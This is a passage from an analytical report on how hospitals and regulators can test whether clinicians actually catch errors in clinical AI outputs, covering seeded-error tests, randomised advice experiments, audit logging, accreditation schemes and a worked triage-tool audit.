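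An AI judge may be too unreliable to carry out the audit alone. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite research in which such judges could barely distinguish an intact note from the same note with a fact removed, the kind of error that misled the chest-pain doctor. They also cite a study in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations and often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. A hospital should therefore use at least two human auditors and report how often they disagree.

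### Planting known errors

Airports have used seeded errors for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that projects stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners get regular feedback on how many they catch. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who falls below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

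Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats, but that probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it, or a weapon that seemed to pass through another object. A screener can spot fakes like these without searching properly for a real threat. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test.

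A hospital would face the same problem if its invented patients had suspiciously short records. It could make the test more realistic by reusing mistakes its AI has already made.

In medicine, radiotherapy departments have tried the method because their staff check each treatment plan before a machine delivers the radiation. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, slipped faulty plans into the weekly meetings where doctors review one another's work. The doctors caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. According to the editorial *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* (Chera, Potters and Marks, 2020), they spent an average of 75 seconds on each case and caught 75% of the errors in the first half hour but only 25% in the last. The test did not involve AI, but it found a weakness that the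 department could fix by holding shorter meetings.

An overall score depends heavily on which errors the tester chooses. *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used errors from incident reports, favouring frequent and severe ones. Physicists caught 67% overall and 92% of those in which the planned dose differed from the prescribed one, but they never noticed that a plan used the wrong CT scan. A hospital should therefore report results for each type of error, including omissions. To test for the failure in the chest-pain case, it could remove an old scan from an AI summary and see whether doctors find it in the full record.

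The test also has to include correct outputs, to show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, asked five physicists to check automated radiotherapy plans for 20 patients. In five of the plans, the researchers had deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong safety margin around the tumour, or both. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses without any false alarms. Two physicists never commented on the margins. The other three found every wrong margin, and would have had perfect scores on margins if the researchers had counted only the errors caught. But they also flagged many correct margins, and the least accurate of the three accepted only 13% of the correct ones.

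Testers should score what reviewers do as well as what they notice. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one of five radiation therapists named every planted error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but got distracted and approved all the scans.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If doctors catch 16 of 20 seeded errors, their score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so they could be missing anywhere from one error in 12 to two in five. If they caught 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Both intervals assume that the results are independent. If four doctors all see the same five errors, the hospital learns less than it would from 20 independent results. If one doctor sees all 20 errors, the hospital learns mainly about that doctor.

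Planting an error in a drug order is riskier than projecting an image of a bomb, because a doctor could approve the order by mistake and it could reach a patient. The safest test uses invented patients in a copy of the records system that isn't connected to the pharmacy or the wards. Talcott's team hid its errors in real meetings, and Chera and colleagues explain that the team placed most of them in palliative cases to avoid treating a living patient with a faulty plan.

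A hospital that tests doctors during normal work needs stricter protections. It should never put an error into the care of a real patient. The software must block every order for a test patient, and a named person should hold the list of tests and be able to stop them at once. The hospital should tell doctors that a case was a test as soon as they have decided. Staff must then remove the case from the records, because another doctor or an AI that reads old notes could mistake it for a real one. Tests also take time, so a hospital should not run them when the emergency department is overwhelmed.

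Seeded cases can also reveal whether software bypasses clinicians, if the tester adds them before the software processes them. A hospital could send a known abnormal scan through software that clears normal ones, or add an invented patient to the records that a triage program sorts, and check whether a clinician ever looks at the case. A test that starts at the clinician's screen would miss cases that the software never sends there.

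Some departments also use seeded errors for purposes other than measuring performance. *Development and validation of a checklist* describes using them to compare reviews done with and without a checklist. *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review*, by Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, proposes using them for training, because a physicist may check several real plans before encountering a serious problem.

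### Randomising the advice

Doctors who catch false statements may still let the AI choose between treatments. To measure the AI's influence on that choice, a tester can prepare two versions of each test case that differ only in what the AI recommends, and randomly assign each doctor one of them. If 70% of doctors choose treatment A when the AI recommends A, and 40% choose it when the AI recommends B, the AI's influence is 30 percentage points. It would be 100 points if the doctors always copied the AI and zero if they ignored it.

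With 100 decisions in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that influence would run from about 17 to 43 points. With 20 in each, it would run from about 1 to 59 points, which is too wide to be much use.

The AI's influence can be good or bad, so the tester also needs cases with a known right answer and a third group of doctors who see no advice. In the invented figures below, Treatment A is correct in every case, and the AI's influence is 30 points in both hospitals.

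| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A when the AI recommended A | 70% | 65% |
| Chose A with no advice | 50% | 50% |
| Chose A when the AI recommended B | 40% | 35% |
| Gain from right advice | 20 points | 15 points |
| Loss from wrong advice | 10 points | 15 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 0 points |

Doctors in the first hospital followed the AI more when it was right, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Doctors in the second hospital followed it just as much when it was wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, its advice would still improve the second group's decisions by 12 points on average, but entirely because of the AI's accuracy. Their judgement would protect against its errors only in that they didn't follow all of its advice.

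The simple gap works here because half of the doctors chose correctly without advice. If 80% had chosen correctly, wrong advice could have lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while correct advice could have raised it by only 20. In that case, the tester should compare the share of initially wrong answers that correct advice fixed with the share of initially correct answers that wrong advice changed to wrong ones.

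Measuring discernment also takes many more decisions than measuring influence. With 100 decisions in each of the three groups, the margin of error on the first hospital's 10-point gap would be about 24 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take around 560 decisions in each group, so a small clinic would have to pool its results with others.

A tester can also keep the recommendation the same and vary how the AI presents it, for example by moving the old scan from the last line of a summary to the first, or by replacing an instruction with a flag, as in the crisis hotline experiment. This method is especially useful when the right treatment depends on what the patient wants, because it doesn't require a correct answer. If more doctors choose surgery when it comes first in a list that has no meaningful order, the order is influencing their choice.

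Such a test covers only the variations somebody thought to try. It also measures influence across a group, so it cannot identify which decisions the AI changed.

### Recording a judgement before the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing can serve as a test as well as a remedy. If doctors record their own judgement first, the hospital can compare the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final answer. A doctor who chose the same diagnosis as the AI before seeing its answer was not deferring to it.

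A test should examine the cases where the doctor and the AI first disagreed, and measure how often doctors switched when only the AI was right and how often they kept their answer when only the doctor was right. In the French kidney trial, participants often kept a wrong answer but almost never gave up a right one, so they were more stubborn than deferential.

By contrast, participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment did worse with the AI than in their unaided first answers once the AI's accuracy had fallen to 60%. Without those first answers, the researchers would have seen accuracy fall but would not have known that participants were abandoning correct judgements.

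A hospital can record clinicians' answers on real cases before they see the AI's, without planting false AI advice. It can immediately count how often clinicians then change their answers, but it may have to wait weeks for a biopsy or a return visit to show which answer was right.

However, asking for a first answer changes how people behave. A doctor who has written down an answer may defend it, or she may examine the patient more thoroughly than usual. If she is in a hurry and knows the AI's answer is coming, she may type the first plausible diagnosis. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who answered first did worse in the last block than those who saw the AI's answer first, so the procedure itself may have affected the final decisions.

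The first answer may not be independent either. If the doctor has already read an AI summary that omits the old scan, the summary has influenced her before she records anything. Experience with the AI can also make her less confident in her first judgement, as seems to have happened in the heart-sound experiment. A hospital could ask for first answers in a random tenth of cases and compare the final decisions with those in the rest. A large difference would show that asking for a first answer was itself changing the decisions.

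### Real patients without an answer key

Unlike test cases, real patients often have no known right answer to check a decision against. If a doctor admits a man with chest pain and the man stays well, he might have stayed well at home too. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution, applied to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge made every decision, but received a computer program's risk scores and recommendation only in randomly selected hearings. The method shows whether advice reduces errors even if nobody can count them all.

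A hospital could do the same with 2,000 chest-pain patients. Doctors would decide whom to send home, and would see the AI's advice for half of the patients, chosen at random.

| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sent home and stayed well | 660 | 705 |
| Sent home and came to harm | 40 | 35 |
| Admitted | 300 | 260 |

The hospital can see that five fewer patients in the AI group came to harm at home, but it cannot directly count the unnecessary admissions in either group. Because patients were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would have been fine at home. In the AI group, 45 more of those patients went home, so there were about 45 fewer unnecessary admissions. The advice therefore prevented about 50 errors per 1,000 patients, although nobody knows how many errors remain. If a harmful discharge matters more than an unnecessary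 admission, the hospital can give it more weight.

The same data can help estimate how an AI would perform if it decided alone, even if no hospital has let it do so. The software can record what it would have recommended for every patient. When it would have sent home someone whom the doctor admitted, we don't know what would have happened to that patient at home, so the method gives a range of possible results instead of a single figure. That range tends to be wider when doctors and the AI disagree more often.

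In the bail trial, showing the judge the program's recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, to about 75% of cases, and the judge went against it in the rest. The judge's error rate did not change significantly. The rise in agreement alone therefore doesn't show that the program helped or that the judge had started to defer to it. The program alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, partly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

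This method suits hospitals because it doesn't require giving doctors false advice and leaves every decision with a doctor. It assumes that the advice affects patients only through the doctor's decision. This assumption would fail if a doctor told a patient that the AI had rated him as high risk and he came back sooner as a result. The method also scores each decision by what would have happened without the intervention. But a patient who would have got worse at home might have got worse in hospital too, so admitting him was not necessarily the right decision.

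### Effects that change with repeated use

The bail trial switched the advice on and off from one hearing to the next. But a judge who has seen hundreds of recommendations may decide differently even when none is shown. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this problem.

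They divide the effect of advice into parts, which are easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a hospital measures doctors' accuracy six months into a trial:

| Doctors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 80% |
| Have used it all along | 74% |
| Used it until now and have just lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points for first-time users over doctors who never had the AI. The habituation effect is a loss of 6 points for long-term users compared with first-time users. These add up to the global effect, a gain of 4 points, which is the only one an ordinary trial would measure. The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the AI with those who never had it. Here it is a loss of 4 points, which suggests that doctors have become worse at working alone. The Polish colonoscopy study lacked this kind of comparison.

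A benefit that shrinks with use has at least two possible causes. Doctors may have stopped questioning the AI, or they may have grown tired of it and started to ignore good advice. The four effects don't show which has happened, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews. Seeded errors would probably help more, because doctors who have stopped questioning the AI will miss more of its mistakes, while doctors who ignore it will reject more of its correct answers.

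One proposed design for measuring all four effects is the "stepped double wedge", in which some doctors use the AI throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. It needs many doctors, because a trial with 12 monthly steps would have 24 different schedules, and one doctor on each would be far too few for a reliable result. The design also assumes that the AI stays the same and gives a single recommendation. Many hospital LLMs would meet neither condition, although a trial could keep the same model version throughout.

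### When people know about the test

Clinicians may behave better during any of these tests than they do in normal care. In Talcott's study, doctors caught 33% of the errors in the first five weeks and 73% in the next four, as more of them learned what was going on. One of the physicists who had ignored safety margins in the study by Court and colleagues began to flag them after the issue came up. *How often do physicians review medication charts on ward rounds?* cites earlier research in which doctors made significantly fewer prescribing errors once they knew someone was auditing them.

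When doctors know they are being tested, a bad result is more convincing than a good one. If they miss half of the errors in the test, they probably do no better on an ordinary night shift. The improvement in Talcott's study suggests that the doctors could recognise many of the errors they had been missing, so more time and attention might have helped them more than another course.

Artificial tests can also make doctors look worse than they are, since people may take less care with invented patients. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of performance. Secret tests on the ward would be more realistic, but Talcott's study shows how quickly news of them spreads, and doctors who feel tricked may stop cooperating.

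Hospitals could test staff all the time, as airports do, telling them that tests happen but not when. If doctors then check every AI output more carefully in case it is a test, patients benefit. The scores would measure how doctors perform under constant testing, so they would not be a good guide to performance if the hospital ended the programme.

### When agreement is sound

A doctor who nearly always agrees with an accurate AI may be thinking carefully every time. Testers can check whether she reaches the same conclusions independently by recording her answers before she sees the AI's. They can also insert errors into the AI's recommendations to see whether she disagrees when she should. An audit of the recommendations she accepted can show whether her agreement was justified, but not how she arrived at it.

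The harder case is a doctor who has good evidence that the AI is right 99% of the time and decides to stop checking it. She would do badly on most of these tests, but her patients might still do better than if she overruled it. The tests measure whether her judgement affects decisions, and the hospital has to decide separately whether it should. If the hospital lets her follow the AI without checking, it should not tell patients that a doctor reviews every recommendation.

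## What hospitals and regulators would have to record and check

If a hospital tells patients that a clinician reviews the AI's recommendations, it needs evidence about all its patients, including those whose cases no clinician opened, and testing individual doctors cannot provide that evidence.

### A list of every decision point

A case that bypasses clinicians leaves no signature, edit or override to inspect, so an audit that starts from clinicians' reviews will miss it. The hospital first has to list every point at which AI affects care. In the chest-pain case, those points are the triage score, the summary of the man's notes, the diagnostic system and the agent that drafted the drug order. The insurer would need its own list.

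Purchasing records will reveal only some of these tools, because others arrive in updates to the patient records system or come from the hospital's own staff. The hospital could find more by following a few patients from arrival to discharge and asking at each step what software had already sorted, scored or filtered.

Each entry should state which patients the tool affects, what it can do without approval, who can switch it off and who chose its settings. In *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, Liu and Liu (2026) call a choice about a tool's purpose, threshold or priorities an "unclaimed decision" if nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it. A triage cut-off could easily become one if the hospital never changed the vendor's default. Liu and Liu would also count people affected indirectly, such as patients who move down a queue when the tool moves others up.

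Auditors can also use the list to decide which patients to count. They need to start from everyone who arrived, because if they take their total from the log of reviews, they will find that clinicians reviewed 100% of cases.

Public information about the products won't provide many of the missing details. Liu and Liu cite a study in which 1,012 FDA device summaries averaged 3.3 out of 17 for transparency. Hospitals will have to get the details from vendors, preferably before signing a contract.

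### What to record

Health-record systems already hold part of what an auditor needs. Products differ, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Record | What an auditor could learn | What systems usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI showed, and which version produced it | What advice the clinician actually saw | Text that a clinician saved, often without the version |
| What it left out or ranked lower | Whether it steered the decision | Little |
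| When the clinician opened the source data | Whether she could have checked the advice | Access times |
| What changed between draft and final decision | Whether review altered anything | The final order or note, less often the original draft |
| What an agent could do without approval | Where a bypass is possible | Permission settings |
| Who paid for content | Whether a sponsor had an interest | Nothing, unless contracts disclose it |

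Access times are the easiest to get, because US privacy rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Hospitals mainly use these logs for security, but an auditor could also use them to see whether the doctor opened the man's old scan reports between reading the summary and signing the order. If she never opened them, she didn't check the summary against them, but a record that she opened them doesn't prove that she read them.

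Omissions are much harder to record, since software that rated a scan as important would probably have included it in its summary. But the software can keep a list of the documents it searched and the diagnoses it ranked too low to display. The hospital should also save the summary exactly as the doctor saw it, because running the LLM again may produce a different one.

AI agents need their own user accounts. If an agent works under a doctor's login, the log will record its actions as the doctor's. Auditors should check what each agent has permission to do as well as what it has done, because an unused permission could still let it bypass a clinician.

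Health records contain little information about industry payments. The federal Open Payments database lists what drug and device companies pay doctors and teaching hospitals, but not what they pay software vendors, so it would not have exposed Practice Fusion's opioid deal. Hospitals could require vendors by contract to name their sponsors and log each time a clinician sees sponsored content.

### Privacy, surveillance and time

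Saving every AI output creates more copies of sensitive information. A hospital can limit this by linking to the documents the AI used instead of copying them, and by deleting detailed logs after a set period. That period should depend on how long it takes to discover mistakes. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum might be enough for a triage score, but it could take longer to find a cancer that an AI missed on a scan.

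Managers could also use the same logs to see how long each nurse spends on each patient and demand faster work, which would make review worse. In Germany, works councils have a legal say over technology that can monitor employees. Elsewhere, a hospital could promise to report results by team and shift, and to examine individuals only when a pattern is extreme, like the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial. The hospital should agree on these terms with staff before logging starts.

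Automatic logs take little of clinicians' time, but written explanations take more. If 300 doctors each spent ten seconds explaining their decision on each of 20 drafts a day, the explanations would take nearly 17 hours in total. Asking for explanations of a random one in 20 drafts would cut that to about 50 minutes.

### How far current practice goes

Few hospitals seem to be doing anything like this. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. That goes further than the evidence supports, because a hospital may have had such a mechanism without describing it in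 a paper.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an NHS trust that studied disagreements between clinicians and an AI system for detecting fractures while introducing it. The trust then used what it learned to write a checklist for later AI projects.

WellSpan, an American health system, uses an AI agent to handle more than 140,000 patient calls a month and limits it to closing gaps in care and monitoring safety. According to AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), a person reviews every interaction before WellSpan gives the agent more autonomy. At two minutes per call, the reviews would take about 29 full-time staff.

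The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, began certifying organisations for responsible AI use in June 2026. The scheme is voluntary and does not certify individual tools (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). The first health system had qualified by August (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*).

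The scheme grew out of *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance that the Joint Commission wrote with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. The guidance advises hospitals to test tools regularly, compare their outputs with known values, build a monitoring dashboard and keep the board informed. It recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. These are sensible ways to find out whether the software works, but a hospital could do all of them without learning whether its clinicians catch the software's errors.

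Radiology is probably furthest ahead. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry for monitoring AI after deployment. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the college will pilot a new accreditation at ten sites in early 2027. Facilities will have to keep an inventory of the AI they use, including some tools that the FDA does not regulate. The programme will also assess local testing, staff training and continuous performance monitoring. The pilot sites would be a good place to try seeded errors, since they will already be keeping an inventory and monitoring performance.

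In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) treat an AI inventory as mandatory for hospitals under the Act. They cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations. The postponement of the high-risk duties gives unready hospitals more time to prepare, but it also delays the pressure to do so.

None of these schemes sets a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. Adding one would cost more money, and hospitals may already struggle to meet the existing requirements. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on the Joint Commission's advice, compliance will plausibly need substantial new investment.

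### A quarterly audit of a triage tool

Suppose an emergency department sees 12,000 patients in three months, 8,000 by day and 4,000 at night. An AI tool gives each patient a priority, and hospital policy requires a nurse to assess the patient and confirm or change that priority before it takes effect. The auditors seed errors by inventing 100 urgent patients whom the tool rates too low, and they also include 100 invented patients with correct ratings.

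The results and thresholds below are illustrative. Hospitals have no established standard to adopt, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, calls for research on which measurements should trigger action.

| Check | Result | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients a nurse assessed first, by day | 7,600 of 8,000 (95%) | At least 95% |
| Patients a nurse assessed first, at night | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) | At least 95% |
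| Seeded errors caught when vital signs contradicted the rating | 45 of 50 (90%) | At least 80% |
| Seeded errors caught when only old records contradicted it | 17 of 50 (34%) | At least 80% |
| Correct ratings that nurses wrongly changed | 6 of 100 | No more than 10 |
| Influence of the rating on nurses' choices | 44 points, up from 25 | Investigate a rise of more than 15 |

Nurses assessed 80% of patients overall, but a smaller share at night. In a test, they caught 62 of 100 seeded errors, but at work they can catch an error only if they see the patient. If the tool makes errors equally often in reviewed and unreviewed cases, and nurses catch errors as reliably at work as in the test, their review catches about 59% of dangerous ratings by day and 31% at night. Hospitals would need both the test score and the share of patients assessed by day and at night to calculate these rates.

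In the influence test, nurses treated 82% of borderline patients as urgent when the tool rated them urgent, and 38% when it rated the same patients routine. This 44-point gap is 19 points wider than in the previous quarter, but the margin of error on that change is about 18 points, so the true change could be tiny. A wider gap could also be a good sign, if the tool has improved and nurses have noticed. Before anyone restricts the tool, the auditors should check whether nurses now accept more wrong ratings.

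The 2,400 patients whom no nurse assessed in time need a separate check. Senior nurses who cannot see the ratings examine 300 of their records, chosen at random, and find six patients who should have had a higher priority. That suggests about 48 such patients in the quarter, though the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 100.

Under the hospital's illustrative rules, the tool may not set the queue on any shift where nurses assess fewer than 95% of patients first. The hospital would also suspend the tool immediately if a nurse changed a test patient's priority and the queue stayed the same. If nurses missed too many errors of one type, the hospital would have a month to fix the problem and repeat the test before suspending the tool.

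So the tool can no longer set the queue at night. The hospital also needs to fix the poor result on old records. It could have the tool display earlier findings about the heart and aorta, then test the nurses again. More training probably isn't the right fix, because a triage nurse cannot read eleven years of notes.

Removing the tool might make care worse. Suppose nurses give 92% of urgent test patients a high enough priority when they see the tool's usual ratings, and 85% when they don't. The hospital should then keep the ratings as advice and have a nurse set every priority. At night, a nurse would have to assess about 22 more patients, which would take about 44 minutes at two minutes each. If the hospital decides it can't spare a nurse for that long, it is choosing autonomous triage at night, and it should say so publicly and judge the tool by the errors it makes on its own.

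### Who runs the audit and who sees it

The team that bought the tool should not run the audit, because it would be judging its own purchase. The hospital's patient safety department is a better choice, with help from nurses who use the tool and an outside reviewer who writes some of the test cases. The vendor should supply logs but not choose the cases. Joint Commission guidance lets hospitals get monitoring resources from vendors, which may be the only option a small clinic can afford. When they do, someone other than the vendor should check a sample.

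Liu and Liu want a named person outside the team that deployed the tool to be able to trigger a review. For tools that patients cannot realistically avoid, they would let representatives of the people affected demand reconsideration or pause the tool, within the limits of the law. Emergency triage seems to qualify, since a man with chest pain cannot compare hospitals before seeking care. Small hospitals could share regional staff or use an existing patient advisory group.

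Regulators could not audit every hospital each quarter, but they could require the inventory and the records, then make unannounced visits to follow a few patients through the logs and run their own test cases. The sampling the FDA has suggested would check the software's outputs, while these visits would also check whether a clinician saw them.

Nurses should see their own results privately, and the hospital's board should see all the team results. The vendor and other hospitals that use the same tool need to know which errors occurred. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, opened one channel for this in August 2026. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend leaving the hospital's name out of such reports, which makes staff more willing to admit mistakes but means that patients learn nothing about their own hospital.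 The hospital could publish its coverage and seeded-error results itself and keep the test cases secret so that staff cannot learn them in advance.

The hospital should directly contact the patients whom the audit identifies. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) proposes a framework for clinical AI that includes communication with patients and redress, though the law does not necessarily require every duty in it. In the triage example, the hospital should contact the six patients who waited too long and search the other 2,100 unreviewed records for the rest. At five minutes a record, the search would take 175 hours.
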